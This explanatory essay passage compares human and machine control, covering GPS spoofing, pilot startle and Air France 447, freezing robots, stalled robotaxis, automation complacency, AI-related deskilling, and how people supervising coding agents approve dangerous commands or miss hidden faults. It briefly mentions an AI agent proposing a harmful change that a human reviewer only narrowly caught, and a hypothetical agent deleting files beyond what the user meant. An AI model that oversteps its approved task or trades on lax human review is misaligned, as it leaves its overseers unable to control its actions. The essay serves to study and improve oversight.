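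That remedy needs a supervisor and a working link. Without them, the machine has to do the checking itself, and often it can. A drone can compare its satellite position with camera images of the ground, and a ship's computer can compare the ship's satellite position with the depth of the water. The Atria's master had independent information and a reason to distrust the receiver, not a special human ability to detect false signals. Designers can give a machine both for the deceptions they foresee, but a person may also catch one they didn't foresee.

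### What an adversary gains

Someone who wants to disrupt a system can attack the person, the link or the machine's sensors. What they gain depends on who can start and who can stop the action:

| Attack | A person must approve | A person can veto | Nobody can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disable the operator or the link | The action doesn't happen | The action goes ahead unchecked | No effect |
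| Deceive the sensors | The person may refuse, if she has other information | The person may veto in time | The machine acts on the false data unless its own checks catch it |

If a system needs human approval to act, an attacker can easily stop it by jamming the link. That can be a serious loss for a weapon or an ambulance drone, but the attacker can't make the system do anything new. A veto, which falls between approval and full autonomy, can be the most misleading of the three under attack, because cutting the link leaves the system fully autonomous while its owners believe someone is supervising it. They can prevent this by making the system stop when it loses contact, but then jamming can stop it too.

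Deceiving a machine can gain an attacker much more than stopping it, because the machine keeps working and does the wrong thing. An attacker can also deceive many machines at once. False signals off Novorossiysk misled more than 20 ships, whose captains would otherwise have had to be lied to one by one. The number of ships helped to expose the deception, though, because they all appeared to be at an airport. A subtler signal that shifted each ship's apparent position by a few hundred metres would have been harder to spot and more dangerous near rocks.

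People are easy to deceive in other ways. The crew of the Vincennes misread correct data with no enemy trying to fool them, and battlefield decoys and camouflage exist because they fool human eyes. CSIS reports that target-recognition software can identify targets despite some of them. But its makers have to keep retraining it as the other side changes its decoys, and until they do, a decoy that fools the software can fool every drone running it.

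Manufacturers can also fix a weakness in every copy of a machine. Militarnyi's *Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* (2026) reports that researchers credit upgraded satellite navigation for the bombs' improvement during 2026. If an attacker finds a way to disrupt a machine, that method may therefore stop working against a whole arsenal within months. People's vulnerability to hypoxia cannot be fixed this way. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Pilot hypoxic due to known pressurisation defect before fire surveillance aircraft accident* describes a pilot who succumbed to it long after the Helios crash had made the danger famous, in an aircraft whose pressure fault was already known.

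## Freezing: people who cannot act and machines that stop

A healthy person who is at her post and in full contact with the machine can still fail to do anything useful in an emergency. People often call this freezing, a word that covers several reactions with different causes.

Startle is the body's reflex to something sudden and intense, such as a bang. Within about a tenth of a second, a startled person blinks, hunches her shoulders and bends her arms. If the threat continues, her heart races and adrenaline enters her blood. In *Startle, Freeze and Denial*, Martin, Murray and Bates cite experiments in which a strong startle impaired thinking and dexterity for up to 30 seconds.

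Surprise is a mismatch between what a person believes and what she sees. It can happen without a sudden event, and it lasts until she finds an explanation that fits. A driver whose car keeps pulling to the left may blame the wind for a minute before she thinks of a flat tyre. She keeps steering during that minute, but she is correcting for the wrong problem.

Freezing in the strict sense means failing to act at all under threat. Martin and colleagues describe an Air Canada captain who abandoned a take-off at Toronto in 1978. He closed the throttles but stared straight ahead without braking or reversing the engines, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway at 70 knots. They also interviewed a military pilot about a student who froze while recovering from a spin. The instructor had to hit the student to make him let go of the controls. A frozen operator can therefore be worse than an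 absent one, because he may prevent anyone else from taking over.

### Leach's explanation

The survival psychologist John Leach studied why people die in disasters they could have escaped. For *Why people freeze in an emergency* (2004), he analysed witness statements, survivors' debriefings and official inquiries into shipwrecks and aircraft emergencies. He explains freezing as a shortage of time. Someone who has practised the right response can start it soon after recognising the danger, but someone who hasn't must first take in what is happening, think of something to do and put the steps in order. If the danger develops too fast for this, she has no response to carry out. Her delay can also hold up other people's escape, which increases the danger and causes further delay.

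In 1985 an engine caught fire on a Boeing 737 at Manchester airport, and 55 people died. Some passengers sat still until the smoke reached them. In *Survival psychology*, Leach (2011) suggests that threat weakens working memory, the small store in which people hold and combine information while they think. He and a colleague tested parachutists shortly before a jump, after landing, and on a day when they didn't jump. Their working memory was worse before the jump, and experienced parachutists were as badly affected as novices.

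Leach thinks this may help explain "no pull" deaths, in which the main parachute fails and the jumper never opens the reserve. These made up 11% of parachuting deaths in one American count. One jumper who died after his main parachute failed had made more than 2,300 jumps, but he had probably needed the reserve on very few of them, so he may have had little practice at opening it. The tests don't prove his explanation, because Leach measured people who were about to jump, not people whose parachutes had failed.

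Writers often credit Leach with a rule of thumb that 10 to 15% of people stay calm and effective in a disaster, most are stunned, and another 10 to 15% behave in ways that make things worse. These figures are quite uncertain. Martin and colleagues apply the last 10 to 15% to all "pathological behavior", which can include screaming as well as paralysis, while *Facilitating Collective Psychosocial Resilience in the Public in Emergencies* gives 15% for people who freeze. Researchers can't interview those who died, and witnesses can't easily tell whether a motionless passenger is paralysed, injured or waiting for instructions.

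The proportion also depends on when someone counts. In *Feelings, Thoughts, and Behaviors During Disaster*, 72% of the survivors described goal-directed actions, often after a period of confusion. One woman was confused for about a second before she recognised an earthquake and began working through her priorities. An observer could have counted her as stunned or as effective, depending on when he looked. The evidence indicates that brief confusion is common and lasting paralysis affects a minority, but it doesn't support a precise percentage.

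### Air France Flight 447

The flight recorders show that the pilots of Air France Flight 447 kept acting, although people sometimes describe them as having frozen. On 1 June 2009 their Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. It was at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, and the captain had left to rest about ten minutes earlier, leaving two co-pilots at the controls. Ice crystals probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The speed readings fell sharply, and the autopilot disconnected.

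A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift. The remedy is to lower the nose. BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, reconstructed what happened:

| Seconds after the autopilot disconnected | Aircraft and instruments | Pilots |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The displayed speed drops from about 275 knots to 60, and the aircraft rolls right | The co-pilot on the right takes control and pulls the nose up |
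| 11 | The aircraft starts to climb | The other co-pilot notices the loss of speed readings; the first swings the stick from side to side, almost to its limits |
| 31 | The left speed display is correct again; the aircraft is near 37,000 feet and climbing | The first co-pilot has lowered the nose somewhat, after the other asked him several times to descend |
| 46 | A continuous stall warning begins | The first co-pilot applies full power and pulls the nose up |
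| About 60 | All the speed displays agree; the aircraft soon peaks at about 38,000 feet | He keeps pulling |
| 92 | The aircraft is falling | The other co-pilot takes control, and the first takes it back almost at once without saying so |
| 97 | The speed readings fail again and the stall warning stops | The captain returns |
| About 130 | The stall warning starts again | The first co-pilot pushes the nose down |
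| 263 | The recording ends with the nose 16 degrees up and the aircraft falling at 10,900 feet a minute | |

Doing nothing would have been much better than what the first co-pilot did. If he had left the nose and the engine power roughly where they were, the aircraft would have stayed near its altitude until the speed readings returned. Crews on other Airbuses had lost their readings in similar weather and flown on.

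The stall warning made the situation harder to understand. The system ignored the angle of the wing when the measured speed was very low, so the warning stopped when the stall became extreme. Pushing the nose down was correct, but when the co-pilot finally did it, the speed readings became valid and the warning came back, so it seemed to him that this action was causing the stall.

Startle may explain the first rough movements of the stick, but it can't easily explain the rest. Even a 30-second impairment would have ended before the continuous stall warning began, with almost four minutes of flight left. Surprise fits better, because neither co-pilot identified the stall and the man at the controls kept responding to some other problem. Both had practised flying with unreliable speed readings in a simulator within the previous six months, but not at cruising altitude, where an aircraft handles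 differently. Years of relying on an autopilot may also have weakened their flying skills.

### Testing surprised pilots in a simulator

We can't tell from an accident how the same pilots would have flown if they had expected the stall. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) tested this with 20 airline pilots in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*. The pilots first practised recovering from stalls in a simulator. Each then faced the same stall twice, caused by a sudden tailwind that cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds.

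In one condition, the pilots knew that a stall was coming. In the other, they thought that the stall exercises were over and that a test of spatial illusions had begun. Just as the stall started, an experimenter asked them to rate how sick they felt, using a scale low down in the cockpit. Half the pilots had the surprise first and half had it second. Landman and colleagues then checked whether each pilot had followed four parts of the recovery procedure:

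| Part of the procedure | Expected stall | Surprise stall |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off automatic engine power early | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Began by lowering the nose | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Lowered the nose enough, for long enough | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Used the trim to help | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

Altogether, the pilots met 46 of 80 criteria when they expected the stall and 20 of 80 when they didn't. No pilot did better when surprised. They also took longer to respond, 4.1 seconds instead of 2.0, although some of that delay came from looking away to answer the question.

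The pilots rated their surprise at 8.4 out of 10 in the surprise condition and 1.4 in the other, but their anxiety was not significantly higher. So people can fail to carry out much of a procedure they have just practised without being particularly frightened. Every pilot recovered, and the surprised ones lost only about 190 feet more on average, so the result is less alarming than the table suggests. The pilots had also practised only briefly, and better-trained pilots might have been less affected.

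Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026), in *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, got a different result for surprise. They had 26 pilots fly eight scenarios while pressing a button once for each odd number they heard and twice for each even one. The pilots answered 0.049 seconds more slowly for each extra point on a five-point startle scale, but surprise had no significant effect of its own. The two studies are compatible, since a person can press a button promptly while misunderstanding what the aircraft is doing. Chen and colleagues also suggest their events may have been too easy to explain. An engine failure slowed the pilots by about a quarter of a second even after allowing for startle, so having a problem to deal with slowed them more than the shock did.

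*Quantifying Startle and Surprise* (Chen, 2025) cites a survey in which 200 airline pilots reported that automation surprised them about three times a year each. Only 1% of the recorded cases led to damage.

Airlines now try to train pilots for these moments. In a study published by EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, forty KLM pilots learned a technique for managing startle and surprise. The study, *Startle and Surprise Effect Management*, found that the trained pilots gathered information and assessed the situation better after unexpected events, and that classroom teaching worked much better when combined with simulator coaching. The pilots were volunteers, so others may benefit less.

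Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery from startle and surprise*, surveyed 239 airline pilots who use one such technique, the Reset Method, in their work. The pilots felt that it prepared them better and reduced stress. But some had missed chances to use it because they felt an urge to act quickly. Vlaskamp and colleagues call this the "startle paradox", because these techniques are hardest to apply when they would help most. The survey recorded pilots' opinions and did not test whether the method improved their flying.

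### The freezing robot problem

A machine has no startle reflex and doesn't panic. But its designers have to decide what it does when its data make no sense or every available action looks dangerous, and they usually make it stop or hand control to a person. Flight 447's autopilot handed control to the pilots when the speed readings disagreed.

Robots that move among people often stop when they don't need to. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause named this the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010). Suppose a delivery robot wants to cross a lobby six metres wide while one person walks towards it down the middle. The robot predicts her position, but less accurately for times further ahead. Suppose the standard deviation of the prediction grows by 0.3 metres for each second ahead, and the robot avoids everywhere within two standard deviations of her expected position. One second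 ahead, it has to avoid a strip 1.2 metres wide. Five seconds ahead, the strip is six metres wide and fills the lobby. With three people spread evenly across, their strips fill the lobby after only 1.7 seconds. Every route forward then carries too high a risk of collision, so the robot stays where it is.

Trautman and Krause argued that even perfect predictions of each person's movements would not be enough to keep a robot from freezing. If four people are walking side by side down a corridor towards the robot, and it assumes they will continue exactly as they are, there is no gap and it has to stop or retreat. In practice, people who see someone coming usually move over a little, and they expect the other person to do the same.

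Trautman and Krause therefore had the robot predict everyone's path together, including its own. They started with the probability of each path on its own, then multiplied the probability of each combination by a factor for every pair of paths at every moment:

1 − α × exp(−d² / 2h²)

Here d is the distance between the two people, or between a person and the robot, h sets how much room they normally keep, and α is a number just below 1. If α is 0.99, the factor is 0.01 when the two are in the same place and about 0.99 when they are 3h apart. The calculation makes collisions very unlikely without forbidding any single path.

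Suppose a person on her own would have a 90% probability of walking straight and a 10% probability of stepping aside. If the robot also goes straight, her straight path leads to a collision and gets a weight of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. Stepping aside gets a weight of about 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099. The robot's estimate of the probability that she will step aside is now 0.099 / 0.108, or about 92%, so it can keep moving.

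Trautman, Krause and colleagues later tested the idea in 488 runs in a university cafeteria. A planner that didn't expect cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as their best cooperative planner. The cooperative planner did about as well as a person steering the robot by remote control. However, the method depends on people noticing the robot and making room. A slow robot can stop if someone is looking at her phone and doesn't move. A car that relied on pedestrians to get out of the way would be dangerous, so car designers have a good reason to accept some unnecessary stops.

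### Stalled robotaxis

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo had programmed its driverless taxis to treat a dark traffic light as a junction where everyone stops and takes turns. Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff that they had interpreted the situation correctly. So many requests came in at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the road for a response, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service and directed the cars to pull over.

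Such a queue can grow quickly. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the remote staff can answer 40 requests a minute and normally get 10. If a power cut raises the rate to 60, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting and a new request takes 15 minutes to reach the front. Even if requests then fall to 30 a minute, the staff need an hour to clear the backlog.

The shortage of staff was a common-cause failure, because one power cut led many cars to request confirmation at once. Waymo said it had introduced these requests out of caution when its service was smaller. Its remedy was to give cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This makes sense for dark traffic lights, but it doesn't help with other widespread events that nobody has programmed for.

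Cars can also stop because of faults in a company's own systems. In June 2022 nearly 60 driverless cars operated by Cruise, then Waymo's main rival in San Francisco, stopped over about 90 minutes after losing contact with a server. On 31 March 2026 at least a hundred Apollo Go taxis, run by the Chinese company Baidu, stopped in traffic in Wuhan and left passengers stranded. The police gave a system failure as the preliminary cause.

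### Where a machine can stop safely

A safe stop is a state that a system can enter without help and in which waiting does little harm. Lifts have a good one. Electric current holds a lift's brakes open, so if the power fails, springs close them and the lift stays where it is. The passengers may be frightened and uncomfortable, but most of them can wait an hour for an engineer. The stop is not safe, however, if a passenger is having a heart attack or the building is on fire.

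A car can stop safely in a parking space but not on a railway crossing. If it stops in a junction, it may avoid a collision but then block an ambulance. The total delay to other traffic also grows faster than the length of the stop. If ten vehicles a minute arrive behind a stopped car and none can pass, 50 will be stuck after five minutes, with an average wait of 2.5 minutes, or 125 vehicle-minutes of delay. After 15 minutes, 150 will have waited an average of 7.5 minutes, or 1,125 vehicle-minutes. A stop three times as long therefore causes nine times the delay, even before counting the time the queue takes to clear.

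Moving out of the way after a crash can do more harm than staying put. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side collision and moved the car towards the edge of the road, as it was designed to do after a minor crash. The woman was underneath, and the car dragged her about 20 feet. A human driver would probably have got out to look. The designers had to choose one response in advance for situations that the car couldn't reliably tell apart.

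An airliner in flight has no safe stop, because its wings need moving air to hold it up. It can circle, as the Helios aircraft did over Athens, but only until the fuel runs out. The nearest equivalent to stopping is landing, which demands more of the automation than level flight does. Garmin's Autoland has to choose a runway and fly the approach, while a lift only needs its brakes to close. When Flight 447's autopilot disconnected, the aircraft was still travelling at about 275 knots, and the co-pilots had to fly it by hand without warning.

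## What happens to a person who only watches

Until the autopilot disconnected, the co-pilots of Flight 447 were on the loop. Supervision like this can combine the strengths of both designs, because the machine works quickly and consistently and a person can step in if it goes wrong. But it can also combine their weaknesses. Every copy of the machine still makes the same mistake, and the machine may finish a wrong action before anyone reacts. The person watching often knows less about the situation, and responds more slowly, than someone doing the work would.

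People who only watch a machine miss changes, trust it too much, lose track of what it is doing, and forget how to do its job. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, describe these as the four parts of the out-of-the-loop performance problem. Most of the harm appears when the machine fails and the people watching have to act.

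One of Kaber and Endsley's examples is a near-crash over the Pacific in February 1985, when an engine on a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power. The autopilot held the wings level against the uneven thrust while the aircraft slowed. The captain then switched the autopilot off to lower the nose, and the aircraft rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before he recovered it. The crew knew about the engine but not how much the autopilot was correcting for it, which a pilot flying by hand would have felt in the controls.

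### Watching for faults that rarely happen

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* is still the standard account of why this happens. It begins with a designer who thinks the operator is unreliable and tries to get rid of her by automating everything he can. The operator is left with the tasks he couldn't work out how to automate and the job of watching the rest. Watching sounds like the easier job, except when a failure unfolds within seconds, and for those failures Bainbridge wanted an automatic response.

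People watching for rare events miss more of them as time passes. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth sat volunteers in front of a plain clock face whose pointer moved one step every second. Occasionally it jumped two steps, and they had to press a key. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second. Bainbridge drew on Mackworth's work when she wrote that even a highly motivated person can't keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour if very little happens. She concluded that it was "humanly impossible" for people to monitor a process for unlikely faults.

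The volunteers in the clock test still caught about three-quarters of the jumps, so "impossible" is too strong a word for that result. But they had about 24 jumps an hour to find and knew more were coming, while an operator in a well-run plant might wait years for a serious fault.

An alarm is the obvious remedy, but somebody has to notice if it stops working. In August 1987 a Northwest Airlines MD-80 took off from Detroit with its flaps and slats in the wrong position. An automatic system should have warned the pilots but failed to, and they hadn't checked for themselves. The crash killed everyone on board except one child. Managers can also make operators keep a written log, but Bainbridge points out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

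The operator also needs something to compare the machine's decisions with. Suppose a program sets the temperature of a chemical process by weighing 40 measurements every second, because no person can do that well. The operator can't repeat the calculation in time, so she can only judge whether the result looks broadly acceptable. If the company installed the program because her judgment wasn't good enough, it is odd to rely on that judgment to check the program, a task Bainbridge calls impossible.

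This part of the argument doesn't always apply, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Someone who couldn't plan a delivery route for 200 parcels can still see that the program's route runs through a lake. The argument is strongest where a wrong decision looks much like a right one. Even when checking is possible, it takes effort. In one study Bainbridge cites, a computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made all the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer's.

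### Skills that nobody uses

An operator usually has to take over because something has gone wrong. The process then needs unusual corrections, which take more skill than an ordinary day's work, but her skills have weakened over years of watching. If a reading moves the wrong way, she can't easily tell whether the fault is getting worse or her last correction was clumsy.

Knowledge fades along with manual skill. Bainbridge compares such knowledge to a subject someone passed an exam in at school and never thought about again. She worried that the automated plants of her time depended on people who had learned the job by running the process manually, and that the next generation wouldn't have that experience. De-Arteaga and colleagues had a similar concern about child welfare workers hired after the risk scores arrived.

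Operators may see the danger themselves. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift to keep operators from switching the process to manual. Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely intervene.

Recent evidence on lost skill comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence of what happens to doctors' skill when the AI is absent. Budzyń and colleagues published it in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025.

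Researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the AI arrived and the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. If the drop was real and nothing else had changed, then for every 1,000 patients examined, the doctors missed adenomas in about 60 in whom they would previously have found one. But something else may well have changed, since the researchers didn't assign examinations at random. Differences in the patients or the season could explain part of the drop. The plausible range for the drop is also wide, from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

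Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found no such loss in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 29.7% of examinations in the first phase and 30.0% in the last. Between those two phases, six doctors got worse, five got better, and two hardly changed. The study could still have missed a modest loss, because some of the less experienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase.

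The Polish study measured doctors who were still using AI in other examinations, while the Norwegian study measured doctors who had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary and disappear once doctors stop using AI. In that case it would be more like a habit of paying less attention than a lost skill. This is less reassuring for a pilot who has to take over in seconds than for a doctor who has weeks to readjust.

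Learning with AI might even help. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had trained with AI support scored better on quality measures in their later colonoscopies, but the study covered only six doctors and relied on past records. The doctors in these studies all still moved the camera and decided what to remove, so the studies can't show how much skill a person loses when a machine does the entire job.

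### What happens when the automation fails

In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had people do a navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that applies specialist knowledge, and then deliberately made the program fail. People who had lost track of the situation took longer to decide what to do. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from working out the answer to receiving it. How much control people had kept made a large difference.

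In 2014 a team of German and American researchers pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it did more of the work within a stage of a task or took over later stages. They calculated how closely the ranking by automation matched the ranking by results. A score of +1 means results always improved with more automation, −1 means they always got worse, and 0 means there was no consistent pattern.

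| Result | Correlation with more automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed and a person took over | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | −0.29 |
| Workload that people reported | −0.24 |

Automation helped in normal conditions and hurt after a failure, though results varied a lot between experiments. Two even found that people were more aware of the situation with more automation.

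The pattern was strongest in six experiments where the more automated system chose actions as well as analysing information, as automatic emergency braking does. There the correlation rose to +0.68 for normal performance and fell to −0.90 for performance after a failure. The researchers thought that choosing an action forces people to understand the situation. This is plausible, but only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure, so the −0.90 is much less certain than it looks. Most of the 18 experiments also used students, who had no skills from years of practice to lose.

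The researchers found no moderate amount of automation that brought the benefits without the drawbacks. In *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), Mica Endsley describes a related problem she calls the automation conundrum. As a machine becomes more reliable, the people supervising it become less aware of what is happening and less likely to take over successfully when they have to.

Making a machine more reliable can make the whole system safer even if its supervisor becomes less attentive. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a machine fails in 10 of every 1,000 tasks and its supervisor catches 8 of the failures, leaving 2. Engineers then improve the machine until it fails once in 1,000 tasks, and the bored supervisor catches only 40% of the failures. That leaves 0.6 failures per 1,000 tasks instead of 2. But the supervisor now prevents only 0.4 failures per 1,000 tasks, down from 8. If the company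 still relies on her as its main protection against a new kind of fault, it is overestimating how much protection she provides.

Strauch (2017), a retired accident investigator, concluded that aviation still hadn't resolved Bainbridge's ironies after 35 years. According to *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, he also saw flying become safer as people learned more about how to deal with them.

### Approving an AI agent's commands

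Software developers now supervise machines in much the same way. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can edit files and run commands on a developer's computer. Until August 2026 it asked by default for permission to run individual commands. These requests formally kept the developer in the loop, but she may have done little more than watch. Users approved 97% of the requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

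A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless. Still, many users clearly didn't want to be asked for permission. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests turned off.

Anthropic therefore tested how often people would stop a plainly dangerous command. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it.

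Only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped the command. About 17% stopped it early in a session, but about 5% did after 50 or more requests. An automatic check stopped 89% of the same commands.

With so many testers, chance could move the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. A bigger concern is that they may not have behaved as they would at work. They weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if a database was deleted, and developers protecting their own work might catch more. On the other hand, every tester met a dangerous command within a single session, while a real developer might go months without seeing one. The drop after 50 requests may be because people tire, or because those who get through 50 requests are those who read them least. Anthropic published the figures to explain why it was making automatic approval the default, so it had an interest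 in the result. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Approval becomes a habit when dangerous requests are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is dangerous and each takes 20 seconds to read properly. A developer would spend about 55 hours reading for every dangerous request she found. At 100 requests a day, she would find one about every 100 working days. When she approves without reading, nothing bad happens almost every time, so she comes to see reading as a waste of time.

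Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, call this "approval fatigue". They also argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who depend on agents gradually lose the skills they need to supervise them. The fall in detection during Anthropic's sessions fits approval fatigue fairly well. A single session can't test for gradual skill loss, and the colonoscopy studies have found conflicting results on it.

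### Confident reviewers who miss faults

Anthropic's testers only had to recognise that a command was dangerous. Reviewing an agent's finished work is harder, because the fault may be something the agent left out. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the provided tests in two, and passed those tests but contained a hidden fault in the other two.

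One task was to add up a customer's charges. The faulty code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again wouldn't reveal this, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. But someone who entered a charge and an equal refund would see that the balance wasn't zero.

The participants had warning that passing the tests didn't guarantee correct code, and most of them did some checking of their own. The researchers traced how far each check got in the 71 usable cases with a hidden fault:

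| What the participant did | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made at least one check beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk that was relevant to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault from it | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more faults by other routes, bringing the total to 28, or 39%. They most often missed a fault because they checked something but not the right thing. In 23 cases, they made only general checks, such as asking the agent to look over its own code. In five cases, the evidence was on the screen, but they didn't see what it meant.

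The code reviewers' confidence was almost no guide to whether they had succeeded. When they missed the fault and rated their confidence, they gave it 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. Average confidence stayed just above 4 in both halves of the session, although detection ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest. Time was a better guide, since reviewers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the fault and 5.8 on tasks where they missed it.

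Between the two halves, participants saw how their first three solutions had done. Detection then rose from 28% to 51%, mainly because they interpreted their checks better, although practice may explain some of this. Seeing the agent fail also seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat this as suggestive.

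Faults were also far more common here than in most real work, since four of the six tasks contained one. The participants were mostly intermediate programmers working on small exercises. Experts fixed 57% of the hidden faults and beginners fixed 17%, but beginners were not correspondingly less confident.

### People who stay involved

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for a whole piece of work, compared with 3% of single permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people look at plans more closely.

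People probably review plans better than they review single commands. A plan arrives before the work begins, there are far fewer plans than commands, and the user can compare a plan with what she wanted. A single command may be the thirtieth step in a job she has stopped following. But the higher rejection rate for plans doesn't show that users catch more mistakes in them. Users may reject many plans because they prefer a different approach, and they may have little reason to reject most commands. To show that people are better at reviewing plans, someone would have to put known faults into both plans and commands and count how many faults reviewers find. The difference in rejection rates does suggest that people still exercise judgment over the goal and the method after they have stopped exercising it over each step.

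In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) found that experienced developers already put effort into these earlier stages. They interviewed 17 developers, 12 of whom, like the researchers, worked at Microsoft. Besides watching the agent and reviewing its finished work, the developers set limits before giving it a task and worked out the plan with it. They also took shortcuts, such as assuming that code was correct if it passed its tests. That assumption would have failed in every hidden-fault task that Dissanayake and colleagues set.

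An agent may not follow the plan a user approves. Mitchell and colleagues warn that developers treat the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent will do. A user might approve a plan to "remove unused files" without knowing that the agent will count last year's accounts as unused.

Experiments with other machines also support keeping people active. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), pilots tracked, monitored and aimed at targets. Under full automation the computer found the target, identified it and fired, while under partial automation the pilot made the final decision to fire. Pilots responded faster on the monitoring task with partial automation, even though they had more to do. They tracked worst when they did everything by hand, so the experiment doesn't support leaving people without help.

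Kaber and Endsley found something similar when they compared ten ways of dividing work between a person and a computer. Thirty students had to remove boxes from a screen before the boxes reached the centre. The students removed the most boxes when they chose the strategy and the computer helped to carry it out. They did worse when the computer also suggested strategies, perhaps because considering its suggestions gave them too much to do. They let the most boxes reach the centre when they worked entirely by hand.

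People do sometimes catch what machines miss. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) credits a human reviewer with stopping a harmful change proposed by an AI agent, but describes the margin as narrow because it depended on human vigilance. A reviewer deciding on one unfamiliar change to a project he knows well is more likely to catch a problem than someone approving her fiftieth command of the afternoon. Whether review is worthwhile when it catches few problems depends on how much effort each review takes and how much harm each miss causes.

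## Who answers for what the system does

On one view, a reviewer who misses many of a machine's errors may still be worth keeping, even if she is less accurate than the machine, because she can explain the decision, answer questions and face consequences. If a council refuses a family a flat, the family can ask the official who signed the letter for her reasons, show her what she got wrong, and complain to her manager or a court, none of which they can do with a score.

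In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) explains why human oversight appeals to people. Public policies have vague and conflicting aims, so officials need some discretion to deal with cases that no rule foresaw. People tend to see decisions by algorithms as less fair, and they often get no notice of an automated decision or any real chance to challenge it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a test called tracing, which a system passes if someone can trace what it did to a person who understood the system and could influence it. In its example of failure, a ration shop in India relied on Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system. The system denied someone food, and no identifiable person was effectively responsible.

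Accountability can also reduce errors. Suppose a program wrongly refuses 100 applicants a year and an official would wrongly refuse 130. The program gives no reasons, so only 10 of those applicants get the decision overturned. The official has to explain each refusal, which helps 50 of the people she wrongly refuses to appeal successfully. That leaves 80 people wrongly refused by the official and 90 by the program, even though the program made fewer errors initially.

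The official loses this advantage if the program's owner gives clear reasons and employs someone to hear appeals. Accountability also doesn't always need a person in the loop. Nobody approves an airbag's inflation, but the manufacturer can still answer for it in court. The argument for keeping a person is strongest for judgments about individuals, such as a prison sentence or a refusal of benefits, where the reasons matter to the person affected. Even then, an official who always follows the program's score can give no reason except the score.

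### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how keeping a person in the loop can make accountability worse. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish thinks the human operator of an automated system can have the opposite role, taking the blame for a failure he had little power to prevent. This protects the reputation of the technology and the people who built it.

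One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open, and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. But they had no direct reading of the water level and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the trouble. Newspapers mostly blamed human error. A presidential commission found faults throughout the organisation, yet concluded that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor "except for human failures".

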